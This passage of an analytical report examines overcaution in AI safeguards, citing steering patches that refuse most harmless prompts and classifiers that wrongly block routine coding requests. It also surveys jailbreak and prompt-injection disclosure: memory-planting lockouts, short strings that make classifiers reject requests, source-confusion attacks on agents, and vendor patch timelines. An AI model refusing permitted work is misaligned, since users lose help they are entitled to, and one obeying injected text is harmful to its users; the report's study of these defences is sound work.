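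Part of the problem is still an ordinary bug. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24271* (2026) describes a flaw in TensorRT-LLM that let an attacker claim processing capacity without limit. A programmer can add a limit and publish an update, but the operator still has to choose how much capacity one customer may use, because no update can determine which long answers are worth writing.

### Users shut out by a memory or a safeguard

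In a lockout, the server is running and the model is able to answer, but the model or its safeguards refuse the user's requests. The first well-documented case involved ChatGPT's memory feature, which saves facts about a user for later conversations. *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance*, a 2024 post on Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, showed that a web page or document could plant a false memory by prompt injection. ChatGPT then refused everything the user asked, even in new conversations.

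The victim could recover by deleting the false memory in the settings or turning the memory feature off. That was easy for someone who knew what had happened, but the user saw only a maintenance notice, and most people would presumably have waited for the maintenance to end. OpenAI had classed planting memories as a "model safety issue", not a security issue. The post describes ChatGPT in 2024, and the product may behave differently now.

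Later research has extended the problem to services that store no memories. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, looked for short, harmless-looking text that would make a safety classifier reject any request containing it. Against Llama Guard 3, a classifier anyone can download, about 30 characters were enough to block more than 97% of legitimate requests.

To use this 30-character text against someone, an attacker has to get it into the victim's own requests, for example by altering the template that the victim's software adds to each message, or by persuading the victim to install one that contains the text. Zhang and colleagues also locked users out by corrupting the model itself. Twenty harmful training examples made a version of ChatGPT refuse 78% of requests, but this attack requires access to the training process. Publishing the text would therefore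 be much less useful to most readers than publishing a jailbreak, which works from the reader's own account.

Restoring the template ends the lockout for that user. The classifier's developers can also train it to ignore the known text, although an attacker with a copy of the classifier can search for another. They could make the classifier less likely to refuse in general, but it would then miss more dangerous requests, which would make jailbreaks easier. A vendor that overcorrects for jailbreaks makes lockouts easier, because its safeguard blocks more harmless requests.

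### Three ways to patch a jailbreak

The quickest response to a reported jailbreak is to block the exact prompt. The vendor adds its text to a list, and a filter checks incoming messages against that list. This takes minutes and almost never affects innocent users, because nobody else is likely to send the same text. But it stops very little, because an attacker can get past the filter by changing a few words.

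In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) collected requests that small open-weight models had answered when they should have refused. Another model then reworded each request in 19 ways, using paraphrases, translations, and changes to punctuation, capitals and spelling. Before any patching, the models refused between 18% and 40% of the requests, counting originals and variants together, so a filter for the original text would have left most of the variants working. A model that doesn't refuse may still not give useful help, and several of the published examples are blunt questions without any trick, so the figures may not carry over to elaborate jailbreaks of the strongest models.

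To catch variants of a reported prompt, a vendor can train a safety classifier. Engineers write or generate many versions of the prompt and add harmless requests that resemble them. The classifier learns to separate the two groups and scores each new message, and the service refuses messages that score above a threshold the vendor sets. The vendor can update the classifier without changing the model, which is much faster than retraining the model.

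The choice of threshold matters because jailbreaks are rare. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are jailbreak attempts. A classifier that catches 95% of the attempts and wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless requests will stop 95 attempts and block about 1,000 harmless requests, so more than nine in ten of its refusals will be mistakes. Lowering the threshold to catch the last five attempts could block thousands more harmless requests.

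The vendor can also retrain the model itself on examples of the jailbreak, with refusals as the correct answers, until it refuses them. In principle, the model can then refuse harmful requests in wordings it was not trained on. Canesse and colleagues point out that retraining can be costly and may change behaviour unrelated to the jailbreak, so the vendor has to test the whole model again before releasing it. This is a lot of work, and some risk, to fix a flaw that affects one narrow subject.

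### Measuring what a patch breaks

Canesse and colleagues tested a cheaper alternative called activation steering, which leaves the model's trained weights unchanged and adjusts its internal values while it computes an answer, to make it more likely to refuse. An operator who runs an open-weight model can do this without the vendor's help, but customers of a hosted service can't, because they don't have access to the model's internals.

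The team began with 27,870 prompts from public collections and ended, after automatic filtering and checks by hand, with 400 confirmed failures, 50 for each of eight models. It then tested patches on four of the models. For each failure it used the original prompt, the 19 harmful variants and 10 harmless neighbours. Five of the neighbours kept the form of the request but asked for something innocent, and five reused its alarming words in an innocent question. A patch receives two scores:

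harmful-neighbour correction = refusals ÷ 20 harmful prompts

benign-neighbour preservation = answers ÷ 10 harmless prompts

A perfect repair would score 100% on both. The results for two of the models show how far apart the scores can be.

| Steering method | Qwen 3B: harmful prompts refused | Qwen 3B: harmless prompts answered | Gemma 4B: harmful prompts refused | Gemma 4B: harmless prompts answered |
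|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 98.6% | 18.2% | 98.8% |
| AlphaSteer | 92.5% | 94.2% | 65.8% | 94.8% |
| AdaSteer | 87.9% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 86.7% |
| AST | 95.6% | 66.8% | 87.1% | 28.4% |
| CAST | 82.5% | 82.4% | 58.5% | 76.8% |

AST pushes every request towards refusal. It blocks attacks very well, but on Gemma it also refused more than 70% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. AdaSteer blocked just as many attacks on Gemma and refused only about 13% of those harmless prompts. AlphaSteer did best on Qwen, but on Gemma it failed to refuse about a third of the harmful prompts. A vendor therefore can't pick one method and rely on it for every model.

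A vendor's usual tests of general ability can miss this damage. On a third model, Llama 8B, CAST lowered the score on a standard knowledge test by only 0.07 points, but it lowered the share of harmless neighbours the model answered by 26.3 points. A chemistry student whose questions resemble a patched jailbreak would notice the difference at once.

The harmless prompts in this test are unusually similar to the attacks, so the figures overstate how often a model would wrongly refuse an ordinary user. The main results also come from small models and only from steering, so they don't directly measure how well classifiers or retraining would work. But anyone can calculate the same two scores for any kind of patch. A coordinator could use them to decide whether a vendor has fixed a jailbreak or only blocked the wording in the report. The coordinator would need the prompt and its variants, but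 could keep them private.

Canesse and colleagues published the model failures they studied, including the harmful answers, because research on repairs needs concrete examples. They added warnings and a licence that forbids commercial use, but neither will deter someone who means to do harm. The prompts came from public collections, so the answers are probably the more sensitive part of the release.

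On an open-weight model, even a good patch leaves old copies unprotected, and users can remove the safeguards from new ones, which makes a jailbreak prompt unnecessary. Researchers from the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI tampered with 21 popular open-weight models and defeated the built-in safeguards of every one, according to the university's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026).

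### The claim that no fix can be complete

In July 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that a team of researchers had argued that nobody can make language models fully secure. Slashdot's *A Fundamental Flaw Leaves LLMs Strikingly Vulnerable To Attack* quotes the article at length. If they are right, Michael Bargury's view that prompt injection can't be fixed holds for every language model, and no embargo could end with a complete fix.

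The article draws on *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026). A model receives the vendor's rules, the user's request, the web pages it reads and its own reasoning as one stream of text. Labels in the stream mark where each part comes from, and vendors train models to obey the user and treat a web page only as information. A model sometimes does the equivalent of a drive-through worker handing over the contents of the till because a customer added that to an order, which a real worker would never do. The comparison comes from Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*.

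Ye and colleagues tested whether models keep track of the labels that mark where text comes from. They placed identical passages under different labels and trained a simple program to recognise, from the model's internal activity, which label a passage had. Because the passages were the same, the program could learn only the effect of the label. The team then took text written like a user's and labelled it as material from an outside source. In all four models they examined, the program still assigned a probability of 76% to 88% that the text was the user's, because the models' internal activity followed the style of the text rather than its label.

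The confusion also predicted which attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent send out a private file, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the model's confusion about the source was lowest and 70% of the time when it was highest. This is good evidence that the confusion matters, and it explains why defences that score well on standard tests fail against people who keep trying. Ye and colleagues conclude that models resist attacks mostly by memorising what earlier ones looked like. Models must then be trained against each new attack, and a model trained to treat a certain kind of text as suspicious will also do so when the user has good reason to write it.

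None of this proves that a fix is impossible, and the paper lists how to design models with robust boundaries between sources as an open question. The reporter used the word "impossible", but Ye told the magazine only that there is "a real probability" that the problem is unsolvable. The paper measures internal activity in models of moderate size and leaves larger ones to future work. Its explanation also applies only to attacks that imitate a more trusted source. Many jailbreaks don't do that, so users could still talk a model into helping them even if its vendor completely solved the problem of telling sources apart.

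The proof that Disesdi Susanna Cox cites is broader, but it doesn't establish how long an attacker must search, and FAR.AI's tests showed how much that time varies between models. A vendor can therefore improve its safeguards a great deal without ever stopping every jailbreak. A finder can reasonably ask the vendor to make a jailbreak hard to rediscover, but not to make all jailbreaks impossible.

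The server crash and the confusion that Ye and colleagues measured have a similar cause, because in both cases text from an untrusted person is treated as something with more authority. An engineer can write and test a rule that separates the two in the serving program, but the model has learned the separation from examples, and nobody yet knows how to make it hold for every wording. The article that Slashdot quotes relays advice that organisations should assume anything an agent does could be unsafe. In practice, that means limiting what the agent can reach, so that a successful attack does less harm.

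| Kind of flaw | Who must act | What a fix covers | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server crash in a hosted service | The vendor | All users, once the vendor updates its servers | Other crashes in the same software |
| Server crash in software that operators run | The project's developers, then every operator | Installations with the fixed version | Every installation that has not upgraded |
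| Runaway output | Whoever runs the service | The cost of each request | Shared capacity, if an attacker sends enough long requests |
| Lockout through a stored memory | The user, who deletes it; the vendor, which can restrict what gets saved | The cleaned account, or the blocked route | Users who don't recognise the cause, and other ways of planting memories |
| Lockout through a safety classifier | Whoever controls the altered template; the classifier's developers | The known text | Other text with the same effect |
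| Jailbreak of a hosted model | The vendor | The reported prompt and the variants its safeguards recognise | New variants and techniques; harmless requests that the patch blocks |
| Jailbreak of an open-weight model | The vendor, for new versions; operators, for their own filters | New versions and filtered services | Existing copies, and any copy whose user removes the safeguards |
| Prompt injection | The vendor and the developers of the application | Known attacks, and the damage an agent can do | Whatever the agent can still reach |

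## Whether publication makes vendors fix flaws sooner

People who favour publishing a prompt argue that vendors fix a flaw sooner once it is public. But publication is only one of four pressures a vendor may face after someone finds a flaw, and it is easy to mistake the effects of the other three for the effects of publication.

- The finder reports the flaw privately. The vendor can reproduce it, but waiting costs the vendor little unless someone else finds the flaw too.
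- The finder or a coordinator sets a deadline. Waiting becomes riskier as the date approaches, provided that the vendor believes the threat to publish.
- The public learns that the flaw exists. Customers and journalists can ask what the vendor is doing about it, although they can't reproduce it.
- Someone publishes the working prompt. Anyone can use it, and the vendor can no longer deny that it works.

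The date of a fix helps to show whether publication prompted it. A vendor that repairs a flaw on day 80 of a 90-day embargo is not responding to publication, because the details are still secret. Publication itself can speed up only the fixes that vendors have not made by the day it happens.

Project Zero's trial of announcing each report within about a week is an unusually clean case of publicizing flaws without publishing their details. Willis left the 90-day deadline unchanged, and Big Sleep, a joint project of Project Zero and Google DeepMind, also took part. Comparing the same vendors' fix times before and after the trial began would give a fair idea of how much publicity adds to the effect of a deadline.

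### Patches in the early 2000s

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, which hosted the Bugtraq mailing list. They estimated that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch. Immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days.

Arora and colleagues also found that open-source vendors patched faster than closed-source ones, and that vendors patched severe flaws sooner than minor ones. Vendors responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not handled. Arora and colleagues suggest that CERT/CC communicated better with vendors and that its analysis of each flaw was useful to them. If so, part of the apparent effect of disclosure may depend on who discloses the flaw.

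Finders don't choose at random which flaws to make public, and any attempt to measure the effect of publication has to account for that. The Shape of Code's blog post *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) re-analyses data that the researchers released on flaws from 2001 to 2003. In the raw data, public flaws stayed unpatched for longer than private ones. The post suggests that finders tended to report the most dangerous flaws privately and that vendors dealt with those first, which would explain why the public flaws waited longer.

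To allow for this, the post uses a Cox model, a standard method for studying how long something takes to happen. The model estimates how each factor changes the patch rate, the chance that a vendor patches a still-open flaw on a given day. It can also include flaws that were still unpatched when the study ended. The post concludes that flaws kept private took 35% longer to fix on average, which would support the case for publication.

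The post's interpretation of its result seems to be backwards. Its calculation multiplies the patch rate of private flaws by about 1.35, and a higher patch rate means an earlier patch. Severe flaws and open-source software also have positive coefficients in the model, and Arora and colleagues found that vendors patched both sooner, so a positive coefficient must mean a faster fix.

The average also hides a change of direction. For a flaw of average severity, whose score has a logarithm of about 1.8, the post's coefficients give these ratios of the private patch rate to the public one:

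2001: exp(1.64 − 0.34 × 1.8) ≈ 2.8

2002: exp(1.64 − 0.74 × 1.8) ≈ 1.4

2003: exp(1.64 − 0.34 × 1.8 − 1.38) ≈ 0.7

Vendors patched private flaws faster in the first two years and public flaws faster in the third. According to the post, the quality of its model is "very poor", so these ratios are no better a guide to the true effect than the 35% figure. They do show how much the answer depends on the year and on how the analyst adjusts for severity. The paper by Arora and colleagues is more careful and deserves more weight, but its 29-day estimate covers only one period, before most vendors had the security teams they have now.

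Neither analysis distinguishes disclosures that only describe a flaw from those that include working attack code. CERT/CC's notices left exploits out, while posts on Bugtraq often included them, so a single figure for "disclosure" averages over both. Someone deciding whether to add the prompt to a public notice needs to know whether including the exploit makes vendors fix the flaw sooner.

### What deadlines can explain

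By July 2019, vendors had fixed 1,629 of the 1,927 flaws in Project Zero's count within 90 days and another 238 within a 14-day grace period. The team published the remaining 60 without a patch. Because vendors fixed 96.9% of the flaws before the deadline and grace period ran out, publication could have hastened at most 60 fixes. The figures don't show how long vendors took to patch those 60 afterwards, which would be the most direct evidence of publication's effect.

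Project Zero credits the deadline for the rest, because vendors had never responded as well to the policies its researchers tried before. Their testimony is useful because they worked under both systems, but they are comparing different periods, and vendors may have improved for other reasons.

The later figures suggest that vendors did fix flaws sooner. Schoen (2022) counted 376 flaws that the team reported from 2019 to 2021. Vendors had fixed 351 (93.4%) and refused to fix 14. The other 11 remained open, 8 of them past their deadline. According to Security Affairs' *Organizations are addressing zero-day vulnerabilities more quickly, says Google*, vendors took an average of 52 days to fix a flaw in 2021, compared with about 80 three years earlier. The nominal deadline was 90 days throughout, so a shorter deadline cannot explain the four-week drop.

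Vendors under the same deadline also differed widely. PortSwigger's *Researchers credit greater transparency and responsible disclosure policies for improvements* gives average fix times of 25 days for Linux, 44 for Google and 109 for Oracle, though Oracle's figure covers only seven bugs. Schoen suspects that vendors have learned good practices from one another. He also warns that Project Zero may get faster action than other finders, because vendors trust its reports and know it will publish. The averages could also shift if the team examined different products.

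A deadline can also make fixes worse. Project Zero used to publish soon after a vendor released a patch, but in 2020 it began waiting the full 90 days even when the patch came early. Afifi-Sabet, in *Google's Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures*, reports a concern that some companies had been "papering over the cracks". Project Zero hoped vendors would repair flaws more thoroughly if they had no reason to rush. A vendor can block a jailbreak's exact wording very quickly without repairing the underlying flaw, so a short time to fix is an even weaker sign of a good repair for prompts than for code.

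### Fixes that arrive near day 120

The longest recent series comes from the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), which has a 120-day deadline. *SoK*, a November preprint by Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), sampled 1,417 ZDI advisories. The median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026.

The median fix arrived within 24 days of the deadline for 11 years in a row, which suggests that vendors work towards it. A company with more flaws than its engineers can fix at once will start with those due soonest, and may leave a flaw that is due in three months until the third month.

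But ZDI may have chosen 120 days because vendors commonly need about that long. Many vendors also release patches on a regular schedule, so a fix that is ready in week 12 may have to wait for the next release. The medians cover only flaws that vendors fixed, not those they ignored. In a year with a median of 119 days, nearly half of the fixes took longer than that, and some may have been very late.

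The dates of individual fixes would help show whether vendors work to the deadline. If they do, fixes should cluster just before day 120 and drop off afterwards, and the cluster should move when the deadline moves. Project Zero and Anthropic are both due to shorten their deadlines from 2027. If the same vendors then fix similar flaws faster by a similar amount, that will be much better evidence of the deadlines' effect than the ZDI medians.

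Other vendors don't need 120 days. Lbath and colleagues found that Google's Chrome browser team fixed flaws reported from outside in a median of 50 days from 2020 to 2023, and in 36 to 45 days in 2026. When a report named an AI system as the finder, the team fixed the flaw in 16 to 26 days. Lbath and colleagues don't establish why, but the gap is hard to attribute to a deadline, and the quality of the reports may partly explain it.

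Vendors also had far more flaws to deal with in 2026, yet fix times hardly changed overall. The public catalogue of software flaws gained 89,749 records from January to October, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The one warning sign is ZDI's latest quarter, when the median fix time was 148 days, but the data cover only six weeks and 28 fixes, too few to establish a trend. If the delay persists, it will suggest that deadlines have less effect when vendors have more reports than they can handle.

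### Who sends the report

The same preprint compares the share of reported flaws fixed in different programmes. The differences between programmes are much larger than any change over time in the ZDI data.

| How the reports reached the people responsible | Programme | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Built into the project's own workflow | OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | 71% of 23,907 |
| Selected reports to outside maintainers | Project Zero, 2019 to 2021 | 93% of 376 |
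| Selected reports to outside maintainers | Big Sleep | 94% of 87 |
| Selected reports to outside maintainers | FuzzingBrain | 58% of 62 |
| Bulk reports to outside maintainers | syzbot, within 90 days | 26% of 8,387 |
| Bulk reports to outside maintainers | Anthropic, after review by an outside firm | 25% of 1,871 |
| Bulk reports to outside maintainers | Patch the Planet | 24% of 2,118 |
| Bulk reports to outside maintainers | XBOW, on the HackerOne platform | 12% of 1,060 |
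| Bulk reports to outside maintainers | Anthropic, sent directly | 5% of 3,216 |

Anthropic's usual policy is to set a deadline for flaws it finds in other people's software, so a deadline evidently doesn't guarantee a fix. Some of its reports may have been too recent for maintainers to deal with. Lbath and colleagues also caution that the programmes differ in their targets, the severity of the flaws and how many reports were valid, so the route alone may not explain the gaps.

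Still, the comparison suggests that a finder who wants a quick fix should first make the report easy to act on. Lbath and colleagues recommend that finders who use AI systems send only flaws they have confirmed, with a proposed repair for each. Someone who reports a jailbreak can rarely propose a repair, since only the vendor can change the model or its classifiers. But they can privately send the vendor the exact prompt, the model version, the number of attempts and a few variants that also work.

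### A jailbreak notice with one reply

The evidence on prompts consists mostly of single cases, few of which have a full set of dates. One that does is *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (VU#667211), a notice published in spring 2025 by the coordinator CERT/CC. Two people had each reported a jailbreak that worked on several companies' chatbots with little change in wording. One affected eight products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and the other affected seven of those eight.

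CERT/CC notified OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and DeepSeek on 6 March, 50 days before it published its report on 25 April. It gave Meta 38 days' notice and X 17. DeepSeek replied on 27 March that it thought the report described a "traditional jailbreak attack" and not a flaw in its architecture, and that it would keep improving its protections.

The notice lists the other six companies as "unknown" and includes no statements from them. Yet CERT/CC also writes there that various vendors have provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak. Both may be true if some companies replied informally, but a reader can't tell which companies made changes, when they made them, or whether anyone tested the result. CERT/CC revised the notice on 29 April, so some changes may have come after publication.

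Nobody can calculate a time to fix from CERT/CC's notice. It does show that a respected coordinator with a publication date could not get most of the largest AI companies to answer on the record. CERT/CC rated the jailbreaks as low in severity on their own, which may be why the companies didn't answer. It explained in general terms how both jailbreaks work, without publishing the prompts, and received only one statement that it could print. Publishing the prompts might have forced more companies to respond.

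### The leak that 28 providers heard about

AI companies have responded better to at least one flaw that was not a prompt. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) showed that someone who can watch a user's encrypted internet traffic can often work out the topic of a chatbot conversation from the sizes and timing of the data packets, even though they can't read the words. This is a privacy flaw in how services send their answers, so the companies' response to it only suggests how they might treat a jailbreak.

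McDonald and Bar Or, who work at Microsoft, notified 28 providers in June 2025 and offered demonstrations on request. OpenAI and xAI responded with fixes in August, Mistral AI in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to act, and several never replied despite repeated follow-ups. The two researchers waited until November to publish, to give willing companies time to finish their fixes.

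The four named companies all acted before publication, about two to four months after the private report, so the published paper could not have prompted them, though the prospect of it may well have. That prospect was evidently not enough for the companies that refused or ignored the report. Some of those companies may have had less to fix, since Google's and Amazon's models were among the harder ones to attack from the start.

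After other researchers showed in 2024 that packet sizes could reveal the text of a chatbot's answers, the internet company Cloudflare began padding each piece of an answer with random extra characters. By McDonald and Bar Or's account, OpenAI and Microsoft added similar padding only in 2025, as a result of a direct report about a related attack on their own services. Publicity and a publicly known remedy had not been enough to make them do so. But the two companies may have responded to the earlier attack in other ways, and the new attack was different enough to count as a new finding.

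These fixes were also partial. On one Microsoft-hosted model, padding lowered the attack's score from 97.5% to 92.9% (100% would be a perfect attack). McDonald and Bar Or judge that this probably removes the practical risk for now, but they don't claim that any of the defences they tested eliminates the leak. A count of days from report to fix would not distinguish this from a complete repair.

### Fable 5 and the government order

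The fastest well-documented response to a jailbreak followed a private report, but the vendor was under far more pressure than anyone who finds a jailbreak could apply. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, with classifiers meant to stop it from helping with cyberattacks. Amazon researchers found a way past them. Anthropic later wrote that the researchers' method got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

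The US government learned of the report and imposed export controls on 12 June. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the order gave no specific details of the security concern and that the government had provided only verbal evidence. Anthropic reviewed a report that it believed was behind the order, and took the model offline for everyone.

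Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers almost nothing they didn't already have. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Even so, it worked with the government and trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks that specific technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

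Anthropic had a working fix at most 18 days after the order, and nobody had to publish the prompt for that to happen. The company publicly described the method in one sentence on the day of the order, but the model was already offline, so nobody could try it. A vendor that suspends a hosted model can safely be unusually open about a flaw, though few vendors would suspend one voluntarily.

Fixing the flaw quickly had a drawback for users. Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Outsiders know the share of attacks it blocks but not the share of harmless requests it lets through, and they would need both to judge the fix. The benefit is also doubtful if Anthropic's own tests are right. The service passes blocked requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, which was one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and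 write the same demonstration.

Journalists and other outsiders confirm most of the dates. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for selected organisations. This version had fewer safeguards and had gone offline under the same order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that weeks of negotiation had brought "significant progress", and he mentioned the company's commitment to work with the government on standards for security assessments.

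This account suggests that the new classifier was only part of what ended the ban. Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to future models, faster notice of serious jailbreaks and a share of its computing capacity for testing. The 18 days therefore include the time it took to settle a dispute with the government as well as to repair a safeguard, and the repair may have been ready earlier.

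The outside accounts help less with the technical questions. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* repeats the 99% figure but doesn't report an independent test of it. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation did test the safeguards, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports the center's verdict, "extraordinarily strong", secondhand from Anthropic.

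### The claim that Anthropic disputed

A second jailbreak claim about the same model was public from the start and was received very differently. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* reports that, within days of the launch, a security researcher announced that they had broken the model's safety controls. Anthropic replied that the demonstration did not bypass its safety classifiers. When the article appeared, neither side had published its full technical evidence, and no independent party had verified either position.

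Anthropic and the researcher may have meant different things by "jailbreak". According to the article, vendors tend to use the word only for a reliable and complete bypass of the safeguards, while researchers often use it for any method that produces forbidden output, even if it works only sometimes. Anthropic could then truthfully deny the claim even if the researcher had obtained answers the model was supposed to refuse.

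The two cases are weak evidence that private reports work and public claims don't. Amazon is a major company, and its report led to a government order that stopped sales of the product, while the individual researcher's public claim carried no such threat. The two methods may also have differed in what they could do, which outsiders can't check. And Anthropic may have quietly adjusted its safeguards after disputing the researcher's claim.

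The disputed claim shows how publicity can fail when nobody can test the evidence. Publishing the full prompt, or having it independently checked, would have made it harder for Anthropic to rely on a definition. Daily Security Review notes that no established process exists for tracking such claims, which left public argument as the only way to deal with this one.

### The missing comparison

No study has isolated whether publishing the exact prompt makes vendors fix a flaw sooner once they have a private report and a disclosure deadline. The software data don't separate the effect of publication from the effects of deadlines and the finder's reputation. In the AI cases, vendors made most of the known fixes while the exact details were still private. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes research on when attack code becomes public,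 but that research compares attackers with the companies that install patches, not with the vendors that write them.

A few cases provide weak, mixed evidence. OpenAI had probably patched a popular jailbreak template before the JailbreakBench team tried it, and the team thought OpenAI had done so because the template was popular. If so, publication led to a fix, though nobody knows how quickly. The crash prompt that Ding and colleagues showed at Black Hat Europe in 2025 had less effect, since the vLLM project released its fix at least 117 days after the talk. However, the researchers' slides already listed vLLM as fixed, which would have removed any pressure the prompt might have created.

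Publication could speed up a fix in ways that privately notifying the vendor can't. Once many people are using a prompt, it shows up in the vendor's monitoring and in customer complaints, and blocking it becomes urgent. But much of that urgency comes from the misuse itself, and the urgency also pushes the vendor towards blocking only the exact text that people are pasting. A study that counted only the days until the published prompt stopped working could therefore find a large benefit even if the vendor had done very little to repair the underlying flaw.

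A fair test is possible with mild jailbreaks, such as those that produce only rude jokes. A coordinator could collect a few hundred that work on hosted models, report them all privately on the same day, and then randomly assign them to three groups. It would publish nothing about the first group, a notice of each jailbreak's class and effect for the second, and the same kind of notice with the prompt for the third. Each week it would run the original prompts, private variants of them, and harmless requests that resemble them.

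The difference between the second and third groups would be the effect of the prompt itself, measured by real repairs, not just blocked wordings. A vendor's improvements for one group might carry over to the others, which would make publication look less effective than it is. The coordinator could reduce this problem by choosing jailbreaks that work in unrelated ways or by assigning each vendor to a single group, though there are too few large vendors for the second method to give precise results. The findings might not apply to dangerous jailbreaks, since vendors presumably fix those faster whatever the finder does.

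## Whether published prompts lead to copycat misuse

Whether or not publishing a prompt hurries the vendor, it gives more people the prompt. The worry is copycat misuse: attacks by people who took the prompt from a publication and would not have found it themselves. Anyone who blames a publication for an attack has to show four things:

1. People who lacked the prompt obtained it from the publication.
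2. The prompt still worked when they tried it.
3. They used it to do harm.
4. They could not have done the same harm without it.

If thousands of people copied a published prompt, that would show only that it spread. Showing that the harm depended on the prompt is hardest, because it requires knowing what the attackers would have done if nobody had published it.

### Attacks on software after disclosure

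In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) looked for attacks on 328 randomly chosen software flaws and found them on only 44. They used records from 14 honeypots, which are computers put online only to attract attacks, covering nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. A honeypot has no legitimate users, so traffic that matches a known attack is very probably a real attempt.

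They then compared flaws that were public but had no patch with flaws that were still secret and became public later. Publication seemed to add 0.74 attacks a day on each honeypot. A second method, which allowed for lasting differences between flaws, gave an increase of only 0.11.

The larger figure appears to depend on a sign error. Between two observation periods in January 2003, attacks on the published flaws fell from 2.24 a day to 0.28, but the paper's table lists the change as a rise of 1.96. Correcting the sign lowers the average from 0.74 to about 0.25, which is small given that the individual comparisons then range from about −2 to +2.6. Publication may well have brought more attacks, but we can't tell from these data how many. Some of the secret flaws also drew attacks, which cannot have been copied from a public notice.

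The study also recorded whether attack code was available for each flaw, which is the software equivalent of publishing the prompt. It found no clear effect from the code being available, but that estimate seems to be based on a single flaw.

When a software flaw became public without a patch, the first attack came 40 days later on average, compared with 16 days when a patch came out at the same time. Arora and colleagues conclude that patches gave attackers new information that helped them build their tools faster. Copycats don't have to build anything to use a published jailbreak, so they could start on the day of publication.

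Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, used far more data. Their summary for LSE Business Review describes 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems, which monitor networks for signs of attack, at 960 firms. They compared flaws that finders disclosed in full with flaws handled through a coordinated process. After full disclosure, attacks began sooner and reached more of the firms, but they also ended sooner, and the total number of attacks was about the same. Mitra and Ransbotham infer that firms put defences in place earlier and that attackers then moved on to other flaws.

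The alerts probably date from 2006 and 2007, because *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?* (Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey, 2008) describes an equally large set from those years. They are also an imperfect measure of when attacks began, because a detection system raises an alert only when traffic matches a pattern it already has. Full disclosure lets the system's makers write that pattern sooner, so some attacks that seemed to begin sooner may only have been detected sooner.

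If the result holds for prompts, it holds best on hosted services, where the vendor can block a published jailbreak. For open-weight models, publication might make attacks on downloaded copies start sooner without making them end sooner. Mitra and Ransbotham also found that full disclosure had a larger effect when people were reporting many flaws at once, perhaps because attackers take advantage of overstretched defenders. The year 2026 is such a period, with more than twice as many flaws disclosed as in 2025.

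More recent figures show how fast attacks follow disclosure, but not whether disclosure causes them. Lbath and colleagues examined CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Among flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of their public record, the median delay between record and listing was 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026. CISA listed between 24% and 30% of each year's flaws on or before the day the record appeared, so whoever attacked those first was not copying the record. Lbath and colleagues also quote an estimate by the security firm Mandiant that the average first attack came 7 days before the patch in 2025, compared with 63 days after it in 2018 and 2019.

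These figures describe the first attacker, who is often skilled. Copycats come later, so they would increase the number of attackers without changing the date of the first attack. In 2026, public attack code appeared a median of 5 days after the record, compared with 1 to 2 days from 2020 to 2025, but attacks did not slow down noticeably. The first attackers apparently don't wait for public code, though the two sets of figures cover different flaws.

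### How prompts spread

People have traded jailbreaks openly since chatbots became popular. Later researchers cite *Do Anything Now* (2023), an early study of these prompts, as evidence that people share them on discussion sites. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say many people who find jailbreaks now publish them on X, and they blame the confidentiality agreements that vendors demand.

*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) attempts to date when a prompt goes "viral". The researchers used snapshots of Jailbreak Chat, a website where users voted on one another's prompts, to simulate which prompts people would choose. In the simulation, novices favour the prompts with the most net votes, while experienced users follow those whose votes are changing. These assumptions are sensible, but the researchers did not observe what anyone did with the prompts. A popular prompt may also have stopped working, as the JailbreakBench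 team's template apparently had on OpenAI's models.

The best evidence that people reuse an attack once they have the text comes from *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), a study of the game Tensor Trust. Each player protects an imaginary bank account with instructions to a language model, and attacks other players' accounts by sending text meant to make the model grant access. The owner of an account can read every attack on it in full and see whether it worked.

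The data cover 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024. For each text a player had received, Chen and colleagues found similar texts that were circulating among comparable players at the same time but had not reached that player. When a text broke a player's defences, the player used it against someone else within a week 10.0% of the time, compared with 0.03% for the matched texts the player had not received. Seeing a working attack therefore made players about 300 times as likely to use it.

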